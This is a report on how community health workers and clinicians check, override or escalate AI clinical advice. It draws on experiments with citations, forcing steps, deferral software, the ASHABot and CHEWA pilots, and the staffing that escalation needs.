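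In small and medium-sized mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw the drawn route, because tracing a line was much quicker than solving the maze. The benefit disappeared when the same route appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which took far more effort to check.

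In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Clinic software could rarely do this, because a program that can detect its own mistake could correct it.

People also checked more carefully when they had more to gain, accepting fewer wrong answers when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Reminding people of their responsibility may not work as well. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) found in *Check the box!* that people choosing job applicants in an experiment checked an AI's recommendations more thoroughly after reading that it could make errors, but not after reading that they were responsible for the decision. Participants in both experiments had what they needed to check the answer.

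*In Search of Verifiability* argues that people can verify an answer only if they know enough about the task to recognise a right one. Health workers often lack that knowledge. Everyone knows that a path through a maze cannot go through a wall, but a worker who reads that a rash "looks typical of measles" can check this only if they know what measles looks like.

The same paper lists 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. Of those, 21 showed no such gain, and the other three showed it even without the explanation. The pattern may be less clear-cut than it looks, because the paper classified the explanations after the results were known.

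An explanation may persuade a worker even when she cannot check it, and it can also replace a check she could have made. Warren and colleagues found their volunteers rated the documents behind the AI's verdicts as the most useful information on the screen, but used them less when the screen also gave an explanation. Volunteers who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanations, and those who trusted it less on the documents.

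*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result among doctors. Sixteen kidney and pregnancy specialists used a system that showed how a patient's risk had changed over time and which measurements had contributed most. They became more confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Senior doctors explored the data to challenge the system's reasoning, while junior doctors explored less and used the system to structure their own analysis.

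### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

Many medical chatbots now cite their sources, which should make their answers easier to check. The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. Before making a final choice, each of the 46 physicians rated whether the model's cited passages supported its answer. The table covers the decisions in which only the physician or only the model was right.

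| Situation | At least one source rated supportive | No source rated supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians thought a source supported the model, they adopted far more of its right answers, but they also gave up most of their own right answers when the model was wrong.

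Every physician saw citations with every answer and decided which ones were supportive, so this was not a randomised comparison. Physicians who already found the model's answer convincing may have been more likely both to see support in the source and to switch. They had instructions to judge the sources separately from the answer, but may not have managed to. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions.

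The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the sources. The model was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw a supportive source and on 66% of the others. If anything, the physicians were too suspicious of advice when they saw no support for it. They avoided 23 mistakes by rejecting it but missed 33 corrections.

A frontline worker would find it harder to judge the sources. Chanda and colleagues warn that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. Someone with a few weeks' training may see the name of the disease and take the passage as proof.

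A citation is more useful to a worker when the cited passage states the answer outright. *In Search of Verifiability* gives the example of Einstein's birthplace, which a reader can confirm from a single sentence in a trusted source. Similarly, a worker who knows a child's weight can check a dose against a dose table, but the table won't help her decide whether the child has the disease that the drug treats. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing screens that show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same topic.

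### Recording a judgement first

The screen can also hide the advice until the worker has recorded her own opinion. Someone who sees the advice first may use it as a starting point and adjust too little. If she has already recorded an opinion, a disagreement may prompt her to look again.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain judged whether defendants in three criminal cases were likely to be guilty. The seven witness statements in each case pointed the same way, but in the last case the AI's assessment contradicted them. Half of the participants gave their judgement before seeing the AI's assessment, and the others saw the assessment first.

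Of the people who judged first, 66% got this last case right before they saw the AI's wrong assessment, and 43% got it right afterwards. In the group that saw the assessment first, 34% were right. The difference between 43% and 34% could easily be due to chance. Few people simply accepted the AI's assessment, but many of the others chose "medium" probability of guilt, which was also wrong.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. The AI was wrong in three cases, and 31% of the people who judged before seeing its assessment got all three right after seeing it, compared with 30% of the others. But Agudo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on pretrial release in which people who judged first were the most accurate, so the method may work for some tasks.

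Asking workers to record their own answer before they see the AI's advice is unlikely to help much when a worker's own judgement is weak, because it protects only the right answers she would have reached alone. The community health workers in the Nigerian study wrote a plan before seeing the model's feedback, and they still followed bad recommendations almost as often as good ones.

Asking a worker to record her own answer before she sees the AI's is easier in some jobs than in others. A clinical officer writes a diagnosis anyway, so the software can hold back its advice until she has done so. An ASHA would have to type a guess about a question she asked because she did not know the answer. If each guess took 20 seconds, three questions would add a minute, and she might also find guessing humiliating and stop asking. Chanda and colleagues expected their 16 questions to take 20 to 30 minutes,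 or up to two minutes for each pair of answers and set of ratings. Two minutes is a large part of the seven that a busy rural nurse has for a patient.

### Making people slow down

Recording a judgement first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick decisions to make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and requirements to name an alternative.

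*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several such steps in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they could see the suggestion. Results did not differ significantly between these three forcing designs, so the table combines them.

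| How often people picked the right ingredient | No AI | Immediate advice with an explanation | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| In all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to slow down helped them resist wrong advice, though they still did much worse in those cases than people with no AI. But overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must also have made less use of right advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with a forcing step.

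This trade-off gets worse as tools improve. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, the forcing steps would lose about four right answers per 100. At these rates, the steps would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong in more than about one case in five. The estimate is rough because it assumes people would not adjust to a better tool.

The participants also knew something about food, since nearly half found the right ingredient without help in the cases the AI got wrong. A worker who never learned the relevant medicine cannot make up for that by thinking for 30 seconds. For the nurse who sees 70 patients a day, waiting 30 seconds for each would also add 35 minutes to her work.

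People found the forcing designs more complex but liked them only slightly less. Asked whether they would like to use the system often, they rated the designs with immediate advice 3.8 out of 5 and the forcing designs 3.6, a difference that could be due to chance. But participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when its advice was wrong. The experiment took about 15 minutes, so it cannot show whether people would still put up with the delays after a month.

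The benefits were also larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, the share of this group who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

Workers' dislike of a design matters more when they can choose whether to open the tool. The ASHAs who rejected nearly all the wrong advice given in the Health Department's name also found that voice cold. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* suggests combining it with the popular peer example, so that a message describes what a fellow ASHA did and adds that the guidelines recommend the same. The experiment did not test this combination, which could make wrong advice even more convincing if the chatbot mistakenly said the guidelines supported it.

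### Arguments for and against

A screen can also show the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. Researchers call this evaluative AI. The worker has no recommendation to accept, so she has to weigh the options herself.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a milder version that kept the AI's prediction but sometimes added reasons why it might be wrong. One group of participants saw these counterarguments every time, another saw them only when they had rated their trust in the AI above 8 out of 10, and a third never saw them. Showing them only at high trust reduced reliance on wrong advice and improved accuracy in almost all the settings tested. When trust was low, showing reasons in favour of the prediction made participants less likely to reject correct advice. Timing the arguments this way could therefore reduce both blind following and rejection without adding text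 to every answer.

But this design needs a measure of how much the user trusts the tool, and asking for every patient would take time. A user's overall trust is also a poor indicator of whether a particular answer is wrong. A worker who rightly trusts a very accurate model would keep seeing arguments against good advice.

Full evaluative AI is even harder for her to use. To weigh three arguments for malaria against two for pneumonia, she has to know how much each symptom counts. If the model is right in 80 cases out of 100 and she is right in 60, she may lose many of the 20 extra right decisions without its verdict. Reading two sides also takes longer than reading one.

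### Advice on request, or only when the tool disagrees

Advice on request takes no time from workers who don't need it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that it may also avoid the resistance people feel when unwanted advice contradicts them. It suits an ASHA who knows she lacks an answer, but a worker who is confidently wrong is unlikely to ask, which is why Penda replaced its request button with automatic checks.

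Background review solves this problem by checking every case and interrupting only when the tool disagrees with the worker. Agudo and colleagues favour a similar order, in which a person judges first and the AI gives a second opinion. They add that someone else should settle disagreements, but many frontline workers have nobody to do this.

In the earlier example with 100 cases, if each case has only two possible answers, the worker and the model, which is 80% accurate, agree on 56, so the software interrupts her in the other 44. The model is right in 32 of those, or 73%. It will seem less accurate than it is, because she never sees the cases where it agreed with her. She may start to reject its advice even though following all of it would still be best.

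The worker may also take the model's silence as approval. In 8 of the 56 cases where the model stays silent (14%), both she and the model are wrong. Penda's green tick can give the same false reassurance.

Background review does not improve a worker's judgement in the cases where the software interrupts, but it spares her from reading advice in the other cases. Even so, visits at Penda took about three minutes longer with the tool, and officers left many valid alerts unresolved until managers coached them.

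### Giving the worker something to check

A more promising approach for a worker with little medical knowledge is to turn the advice into something she can observe. The screen can name a sign to look for, a measurement to repeat or a question to ask the patient. She needs to know how to look for the sign and what to do about the result, but not why the sign matters.

The tool's best guess for an 18-month-old boy who has had a fever and a cough for two days might be malaria. An ordinary explanation might read "Probable malaria: fever, rainy season, many local cases". All three reasons could be true even if the boy had pneumonia, so they don't help the worker tell the two apart. A better screen would give her a few checks to do before any treatment.

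| What the screen asks her to do | Result | What she does next |
|---|---|---|
| Offer the boy a drink, and ask whether he has had fits or vomits everything | He cannot drink, or the answer to either question is yes | Refers him urgently, whatever the suspected illness |
| Do a rapid malaria test | Negative | Looks for another cause instead of giving the malaria drug |
| Count his breaths for a full minute while he is calm | 40 or more, the World Health Organization's threshold at his age | Follows the guideline for pneumonia, even if the malaria test is positive |
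| Weigh him and find his weight on the printed dose chart | The chart and the screen give different doses | Uses the chart and reports the difference |

The malaria test and breath count help check the diagnosis, and the weight helps check the dose. Checking for the danger signs in the first row protects the boy even if the model is wrong about his illness, so those signs should come from a fixed list. If the model selected all the checks, it might leave out the one that would reveal its mistake.

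An imperfect check can still be useful. Suppose a check flags half of the model's wrong answers and one in twenty of its right ones. If the model is right in 80 of 100 cases, the check would flag 14 cases, 10 of them real mistakes. A worker who used her own judgement in those 14 and followed the model in the rest would get about 84 right instead of 80. If the model is right in 95 cases, the same approach would leave her very slightly worse off than following all the advice. She would then need a better option than her own judgement for the flagged cases, such as a second test or a colleague.

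The checks in the table would take perhaps five minutes of her attention, although she could count breaths while waiting for the malaria test. That is too long to spend on every patient at a crowded clinic, so the screen should leave out any check that could not change what she does. A prompt to test is not always an improvement, as the needless tests in the Nigerian study showed.

Neither Buçinca and colleagues nor Agudo and colleagues tested prompts of this kind, but some field studies tested something similar. The compulsory questions in Tanzania's ePOCT+ app seem to have led workers to examine children somewhat more fully, though the workers also entered many answers without checking. Antibiotic use was much lower with the app, but the app combined the questions with treatment advice and other support, so the trial cannot show how much the questions contributed.

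The Nigerian results are less encouraging, because workers seldom appeared to act on good recommendations about history and examination, though they may have made some checks without recording them. At Penda, Vyonne Njeri found a heart murmur after acting on such a prompt, but one case cannot show how often prompts help. The specialists interviewed by Zhu and colleagues wanted the system to suggest specific follow-up tests.

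Researchers could test prompts directly by giving health workers the same advice with and without them, and making some of the advice deliberately wrong. Actors could play the parents and a mannequin the child, so that workers could count breaths or ask about fits without putting a real patient at risk. Researchers could then measure whether the prompts led workers to reject more of the wrong advice, whether workers still followed the right advice, and how long the checks took.

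## When should a case go to someone else?

A worker may need to escalate a case that her own checks do not settle, because even the best screen cannot give her a laboratory or a doctor's training. A programme can tell her to escalate when the model's confidence is low, when she is unsure, or when she disagrees with the model's advice.

### What each trigger misses

Escalating cases when the model's stated confidence is low is the easiest rule to automate, because the software can apply it without human input. But it catches only the mistakes that come with low stated confidence. In the medical examination test described earlier, escalating every answer with a stated confidence below 90% would have missed three-quarters of GPT-6 Sol's mistakes.

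A worker's doubts can reflect information the model does not have, such as how ill a child looks. But she will not escalate a case if she is confident and wrong, and she may not want to admit that she is unsure. ASHAs told Ramjee and colleagues that they hesitated to ask nurse-midwives or doctors simple questions because they had been scolded before. One ASHA who had given two babies each other's vaccines at a crowded session asked ASHABot what to do, and was relieved to read that she could give the missed vaccines the following month. That may have been good advice, but a supervisor would also have wanted to know about the mix-up.

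Disagreement between a worker and the AI is a useful trigger for referral because people and AI tend to make different mistakes. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which groups of AI models outperformed 85% of human diagnosticians, yet people often knew the right diagnosis when the AI failed. A community health worker would know it less often than those diagnosticians, and she can only disagree if she forms her own opinion and keeps it after seeing the advice. At Penda, more than half of the harmful recommendations that Agweyu and colleagues identified ended up in the officers' final notes, so no disagreement remained to prompt a second look.

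None of these triggers works when the worker and the model confidently make the same mistake. Suppose a health worker sees a feverish child in the rainy season, suspects malaria and does not notice that the child's neck is stiff. The model has only her description, so it may also answer malaria with high confidence, even if the child has meningitis. In the earlier example with 100 cases, the worker and the model were both wrong in only 8 because their errors were independent. If the worker had also been wrong in every case the model got wrong, both would have been wrong in 20. With only two possible answers, theirs would have matched in all 20, so comparing them would have revealed none of the model's mistakes.

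High agreement between workers and a tool is weak evidence that patients are safe. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that an AI system for tracking feverish illness agreed closely with village health workers in four districts. The system and the workers may have agreed because both were usually right or because both made the same mistakes. Only laboratory tests or patient follow-up could show which.

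A fixed list of danger signs, like the one in the earlier example of the boy with a fever, partly closes this gap. But it protects only patients who have those signs, and only if the worker looks for them.

### How software learns which cases to pass on

The simplest method is selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence is high enough. Developers run the model on past cases with known answers and record its confidence in each. For every possible cut-off, they count how many cases the model would keep and how many of those it would get wrong. They choose a cut-off with an acceptable error rate, and the software passes on every new case where the model's confidence is below it. This method does not account for whether the person who receives the case will do better than the model.

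Learning to defer takes that person's record into account. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, describe a version in which the diagnostic model stays fixed and a second model, called the rejector, learns who should decide each case. Developers train the rejector on past cases for which they have the model's answer, the expert's answer and the right answer. It receives a penalty for each wrong decision and a smaller one for using the expert's time, and it learns to keep the total low. In effect, it passes on a case when:

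> (chance that the expert is right − chance that the model is right) × harm from a mistake > cost of asking the expert

A medical example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that CoDoC either accepts an AI's reading of a medical image or hands the case to a clinician, based on the AI's confidence score. The next table illustrates this with invented figures for 1,000 chest X-rays from patients whose tuberculosis status is known.

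| Model's estimated chance of tuberculosis | X-rays | Model right | Clinician right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 600 | 588 | 564 | Model |
| 10–40% | 150 | 105 | 120 | Clinician |
| 40–70% | 100 | 55 | 80 | Clinician |
| Above 70% | 150 | 138 | 129 | Model |

The model alone gets 886 of these X-rays right, and the clinician alone gets 893. Dividing the work between them gets 926 right, with the clinician reading only 250. But suppose the clinician is right on only 90 of the 150 X-rays in the 10–40% band. Selective prediction would still pass them to the clinician, because the model's confidence has not changed, and 15 fewer would be read correctly than if the model had kept them. Software that accounted for the clinician's record would leave those X-rays to the model.

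In tests on breast cancer and tuberculosis images, CoDoC correctly cleared more healthy people than having one or two people read every image, and it needed fewer human readings. But Google DeepMind describes the medical setting as hypothetical, so the tests do not show how clinicians would behave if they knew software had selected their cases.

Sun and colleagues tested software that chose whether AI or a radiologist should read a chest X-ray, using 324 X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI. Accuracy was 92.0% for the AI alone, 91.9% for the radiologists alone and 92.3% for the radiologists with AI. Software that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist did no better, at 92.0%. When the software could also choose a radiologist with AI advice, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and radiologists had to read 38% of the cases. The three-way choice also did better on two larger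 sets of X-rays, but Sun and colleagues simulated the AI-assisted readings for those sets.

In the main test, a rejector that used only the disease in question did as well as the best of those that used more information. A hospital could print such a rule as a list of who should decide for each disease. That would suit a poor district much better than a second AI model, though someone would still have to work out what goes on the list.

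Referring cases to doctors can also require more doctors than most districts could find. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, software that identified patients' other illnesses from medical records had to refer about half of the patients to raise its F1 score on the rest from 0.70 to 0.82. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

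Collecting the data is a bigger obstacle. CoDoC learned from records of patients' true diagnoses, according to Medical Xpress' *An AI system to figure out when to trust AI-based medical diagnoses* (2023). A district would need the model's answer, a nurse's independent answer and a confirmed diagnosis for the same patients. Many clinics lack the tests to confirm a diagnosis, and a nurse normally sees only the cases referred to her, so nobody knows how she would have handled the others.

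Even for radiologists, who are well studied, Sun and colleagues found only one suitable public dataset. Different radiologists had read different images in it, so the researchers had to merge the readings into those of one average expert. Their software therefore could not learn whether one radiologist was better than another at spotting fractures. In a district where nurses often change jobs, records of past performance would also go out of date.

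Having few confirmed cases makes the comparison even harder. If the model gets 40 of 50 confirmed pneumonia cases right and the nurse gets 45, the difference could be due to chance. Collecting 50 cases for each of a dozen conditions would take 600 confirmed diagnoses and still leave many of the comparisons inconclusive.

### What happened to ASHABot's unanswered questions

ASHABot uses a simpler rule and passes a question to someone else when its library has no answer. The library began with the seven-part ASHA training module. The charity Khushi Baby then collected 197 questions that ASHAs often ask. The chatbot could not answer 76 of them, so the team added documents on those subjects.

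When the library has no answer, ASHABot tells the ASHA so and forwards the question to several auxiliary nurse-midwives. Once at least three have given relevant replies, GPT-4 combines them into one answer, using a majority vote if the replies conflict. If there are too few replies or the vote is tied, the software asks more nurse-midwives. After doctors on the research team approve new material from these replies, it enters the library, and the next ASHA with the same question can get an immediate answer.

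Ramjee and colleagues tested this system for 107 days in 2024 with 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives in Salumbar, Rajasthan. Few questions completed the whole process, as the table shows.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Clinical questions from ASHAs | 1,612 |
| Questions ASHABot could not answer | 264 |
| Requests for help sent to nurse-midwives | 6,915 |
| Requests they accepted | 1,491 |
| Questions that received a combined answer | 19 |

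Only 7% of the forwarded questions received a combined answer, and those answers took 59 hours on average. By then, the ASHAs had usually found an answer elsewhere. A combined answer required three replies, and the nurse-midwives gave an average of 2.3 per question, which partly explains why so few questions were answered. ASHABot could probably have answered many more by accepting a single reply, but one person's mistake could then have reached the ASHA unchecked.

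The rule also did not catch wrong answers, because ASHABot forwarded only the questions it could not answer. Before the field test, two doctors rated samples of its replies 94% and 85% accurate.

The ASHAs had all been offered a short training session that warned them about ASHABot's possible mistakes, but they came to treat it as an authority. At first they tested it with questions they could answer themselves, but they checked its replies less as their confidence grew. They were inclined to believe it over a nurse-midwife if the two disagreed. Its welcome messages mentioned the state health ministry, and one ASHA reasoned that "whatever the government says is correct". Even its refusals increased their trust, because the ASHAs felt that it admitted when it did not know something.

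One ASHA took a disagreement with ASHABot to her supervisor, a nurse-midwife. The ASHA had learned that women should take iron tablets at night after food, but ASHABot recommended the morning on an empty stomach. Her supervisor agreed with her, and she kept to the old rule. Ramjee and colleagues considered ASHABot's answer correct, so escalation reinforced a mistake that the worker and her supervisor shared.

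The nurse-midwives had little reason to answer. They received no reward for the extra work, and some thought experienced ASHAs should already know such basic answers. They also worried about leaving a record of what they did not know. "What if it is a simple question? They will judge me," one said. Most ignored the questions they could not answer rather than admit they did not know.

Many questions also lacked the facts needed to answer them safely. Some ASHAs asked for a dose without specifying whether the patient was a mother or a newborn. Another asked how long a pregnant woman could safely walk. A nurse-midwife did not reply because the answer depended on whether the pregnancy was high-risk, and ASHABot gave her no way to ask. The software could have prevented some of these failures by asking for the patient's age, weight or stage of pregnancy before forwarding the question.

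*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* describes a system that sends a case to a person when its language model's diagnosis is uncertain, along with the main reasons for and against that diagnosis. This could save a nurse-midwife time, but persuasive reasons might also lead her to repeat the model's mistake.

### Experts who call the worker back

A hotline in Nigeria addresses shared mistakes by having experts review answers that nobody has questioned. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes the hotline, CHEWA (Community Health Extension Worker Assistant). Workers in Kano and Oyo states call a free number from a basic phone, describe a patient and hear a language model's advice.

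During the trial, medical experts review the transcripts within an hour. If they find an unsafe answer, an expert calls the worker with the correct information, and the worker tries to reach the patient to correct the diagnosis and treatment. This check doesn't depend on the worker noticing the error. But an hour is long enough for a patient to go home and take the wrong medicine, and the reviewers can judge only what the worker said on the phone.

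PATH and the company Viamo began recruiting patients for the trial in June 2025 and planned to include 100 workers and about 3,000 patient encounters. PATH does not appear to have published results by early December 2026. PATH's *CHEWA* (2025) cites a 2010 study from southern Nigeria in which such workers had good results when they could phone a physician. The hotline is meant to provide similar help without a physician on every call. If reviewers have to correct many answers, it will save much less staff time.

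### Would a model refer the right patients?

Rwanda's community health workers follow a fixed set of questions to help decide whom to send to a health centre. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) reports that the questions leave out some details, so workers refer some patients too late and others needlessly.

*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned study of whether a language model would make better referral decisions than frontline workers. In two districts, 100 workers would record 800 consultations. Software would translate the transcripts into English, and GPT-4 would decide whether to refer each patient. The workers would not see its decisions, so they could not affect anyone's care. A panel of three general practitioners would then read each transcript and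 judge both the worker's decision and the model's.

This design is safe, but it may favour the model. A worker might refer a baby who looks limp without saying so aloud, and a panel that has only the transcript could judge the referral unnecessary. In a second comparison, the panels also consider how the patient was doing after five or 14 days. The study excludes emergencies, so it cannot test the model on the patients for whom a missed referral would do the most harm.

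To choose the sample size, Menon and colleagues assumed that the workers would make the right decision in 73.3% of cases. That was the general practitioners' score in Rutunda and colleagues' earlier comparison, in which the best model scored 92.0%. If those figures held for referrals, asking a general practitioner to overrule the model would often make the decision worse. But the earlier comparison measured agreement with medical consensus on written questions. The Borgen Project, an anti-poverty organisation, points out that it also treated the clinician's first reply as final. On a real call, a doctor could ask about the baby's breathing before answering, and at a clinic, the doctor could examine the baby.

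PATH expected results in September 2025, but none appear to have come out by early December 2026. A later trial would still have to show whether workers follow the model's referral advice and whether patients benefit.

### How many nurses would it take?

Suppose a district has 200 health workers who each see 20 people a day, and the software flags 10% of cases for a nurse. The 4,000 daily consultations produce 400 escalations a day. A nurse who spends eight minutes on each can handle 60 in an eight-hour day, so the district needs seven nurses (400 ÷ 60 = 6.7). The next table shows what happens if the district has fewer nurses and cases queue.

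| Nurses at work | Cases answered each day | Cases left over each day | Backlog after five days | Extra wait for a new case by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 400 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 6 | 360 | 40 | 200 | About half a working day |
| 5 | 300 | 100 | 500 | Almost two working days |
| 3 | 180 | 220 | 1,100 | About six working days |

Seven nurses have very little spare capacity. If one is off sick, 40 cases go unanswered, and if the software flags 12% of patients one day, 60 go unanswered. PROMPTS, a Kenyan text-message service for pregnant women, shows that this workload is realistic. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) reports that the service receives 15,000 questions a day and sends the 7% that seem urgent to nurses. That is about 1,050 a day for a team of 18, or 58 each if all of them worked every day. The nurses also audit routine answers,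 and the team has to cover nights.

A district with only five nurses could raise the threshold so that the software flags 7.5% of cases instead of 10%. The cases it no longer flags should be those that can safely wait or that a nurse would handle no better than the model. If the district takes cases in order of arrival, a baby with fast breathing may wait behind a question about diet. Having experts review every consultation, as CHEWA does, would need far more staff. At three minutes each, 4,000 transcripts would take 25 people a full day.

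Escalation also costs patients money if they have to travel. Suppose the model is wrong in 200 of the 4,000 cases and flags 400 cases, including half of the wrong ones. If workers send all 400 patients to a clinic, 300 of them travel even though the model was right. At $5 each in fares and lost earnings, those unnecessary trips cost families $1,500 a day, or $15 for each of the 100 mistakes that the clinic could correct. The other 100 mistakes get no extra check because the model didn't flag them.

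A phone call beforehand could spare most of these families the trip. If nurses correctly cleared 240 of the 300 by phone, the cost of needless journeys would fall to $300 a day. But if they also wrongly cleared 10 of the 100 patients who had received bad advice, those 10 would miss the chance to have it corrected. That risk may be acceptable for a rash, but not for a newborn who will not feed.

Many patients who need to go to a clinic or hospital never arrive. *Challenges in non-communicable disease mitigation among community health workers* describes South Africans who could not afford the transport and clinics that disregarded health workers' referrals. In Uganda, some clinics did not offer the service the patient needed. Nigerian health workers heard nothing back from hospitals and had to call patients to find out what had happened. A needless trip may also make a family less willing to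 go later, when their child is seriously ill.

### When nobody answers

Before a worker asks for help, she needs to know how long to wait and what to do if no reply comes. In the district with three nurses, referring everyone would mean 220 extra journeys a day, about 165 of them unnecessary. Following the model every time would leave its mistakes uncorrected in the cases it marks as unsure, and her own judgement may be little better in those cases.

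The safer default depends on what a mistake or a delay would do to the patient. If a child has a danger sign, the worker should send the child to hospital without waiting for a nurse. If she is unsure of a drug dose for a newborn, she should not give it until she has checked it against a dose chart or with someone else. If treatment cannot wait, she should refer the baby. For a mild illness, she can follow the advice, tell the family which signs should bring them back and arrange to see the patient again.

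ASHAs already made some of these distinctions when ASHABot had no answer. One who worried about giving infants too much iron syrup asked a community health officer, who reassured her that an extra drop or two would do no harm. Another asked ASHABot three times for a list of hospitals that offered free treatment under a government scheme. When it could not provide one, she sent people to the two hospitals she knew. ASHAs usually dropped questions they had asked only out of curiosity.

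A follow-up visit can catch some mistakes that nobody suspected at the time. Rwandan health workers normally check on patients after five days, though a sick baby would need a visit much sooner. *Implementation and evaluation of a community health workers led digital integrated diseases* found that a digital screening tool in Rwanda reduced the burden on health facilities but recommended close follow-up to detect patients who were getting worse.

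Emergency plans also have to allow for transport that does not come. *Digital Health Interventions in Emergency Obstetric and Newborn Care Services* reports that a Ugandan call centre sent ambulances for 84% of 2,911 calls about mothers and newborns, while a service in Ghana met 61% of its ambulance requests. A worker therefore needs a local driver's number as well as a hotline. A working connection can bring large benefits. In Colombia, a programme of remote support and training between two hospitals was associated with 78% lower odds of a baby dying around birth, but the study included only 250 patients, and the true reduction could be anywhere from 29% to 93%.

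If nobody answers, the software should record when the worker asked, what she did next and why. Otherwise she may get the blame for a decision she tried to pass on, and her managers will not know that the district has too few nurses.

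## If the worker cannot check the tool, who should?

When there are too few nurses to take difficult cases, the frontline worker is often the only person between a tool's advice and the patient. Many governments rely on workers in this position to catch the tool's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for such oversight and found that they rest on the assumption that people can provide it. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy.

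Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies also do harm by making a faulty tool look safer and letting the agency and the vendor blame frontline staff when it fails. An ASHA who passed on a wrong dose from a chatbot could be blamed because she made the decision, even though she had no way of knowing the dose was wrong.

Green would make the institution responsible. Before an agency could use an algorithm, it would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would review both. To count ASHAs as a safeguard, a health department would first have to test whether they reject wrong answers. In the Rajasthan experiment, ASHAs followed 59% of the wrong answers to questions their training had covered, so the department would need another safeguard.

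### What the worker can still catch

One reply to Green is that a weak check is better than none. Green cites some evidence for this. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Allegheny County staff investigated many families even though a software fault had wrongly lowered their risk scores. In their record review at Penda, Agweyu and colleagues found that officers did not act on 48 of the 115 harmful replies. In one of these cases, the officer disregarded an unsafe recommendation, made the right diagnosis and referred the patient. But officers also did not act on most of the helpful advice, so they probably ignored some of the 48 through inattention rather than good judgement.

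Workers also have local knowledge. Penda's model flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, but an officer who had worked in Nairobi for a month would know that lower readings are expected there because the city lies at about 1,800 metres.

This is a good argument for letting workers refuse advice, especially when they can name a fact the tool lacked, but not for relying on them to catch a wrong dose or a missed diagnosis they have never learned about.

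The charity Last Mile Health wants community health workers to question and override recommendations that go against their judgement. If a worker's judgement is less accurate than the tool, overriding it could easily lead to more mistakes. The charity also cites a survey of more than 200 community health workers in 12 countries, in which 80% already used AI in their work. Half had received no training in it or only very brief training, and one in six did not feel confident about when to question or override it.

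In Ethiopia, Last Mile Health and the health ministry have so far put a better trained person between the health worker and the tool. Health workers phone a call centre, where clinical supervisors use an AI tool called HEP Assist and talk them through the case. By March 2026 the service had handled more than 6,700 consultations and "resolved" 90% of them, meaning that the worker got the guidance she asked for, whether or not anyone confirmed it was right. The partners now plan to give the tool directly to at least 1,800 health workers. This will make it quicker to use but remove the supervisor's check, so the programme will need another way to find wrong answers.

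### What an organisation can do

The cheapest way to find mistakes is to test the tool before launch on questions from the people who will use it, as Rutunda and colleagues did in Rwanda. A smaller programme could learn a lot from a few hundred questions if they include local abbreviations, local drug names and every language its workers use. Such a test could have caught Penda's problems with altitude and "FGC".

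The organisation can then run the tool silently on real patients' records, hiding its advice from workers while doctors compare that advice with what the patients needed. This shows how often the tool is wrong on ordinary notes and how many alerts a day it would produce, without exposing patients to bad advice. Someone should still read the most serious alerts quickly, because some will concern patients in danger. A silent run cannot show what workers will do with the advice once they see it.

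After launch, reviewers should grade a random sample of the tool's advice rather than wait for complaints, since the Nigerian workers reported errors in only 3 of 642 encounters. If reviewers rely only on the worker's notes, they may miss whatever the worker missed. Having a physician re-examine each patient, as Abaluck and colleagues did, is too expensive for every audit, but a programme could do it for a few patients each month.

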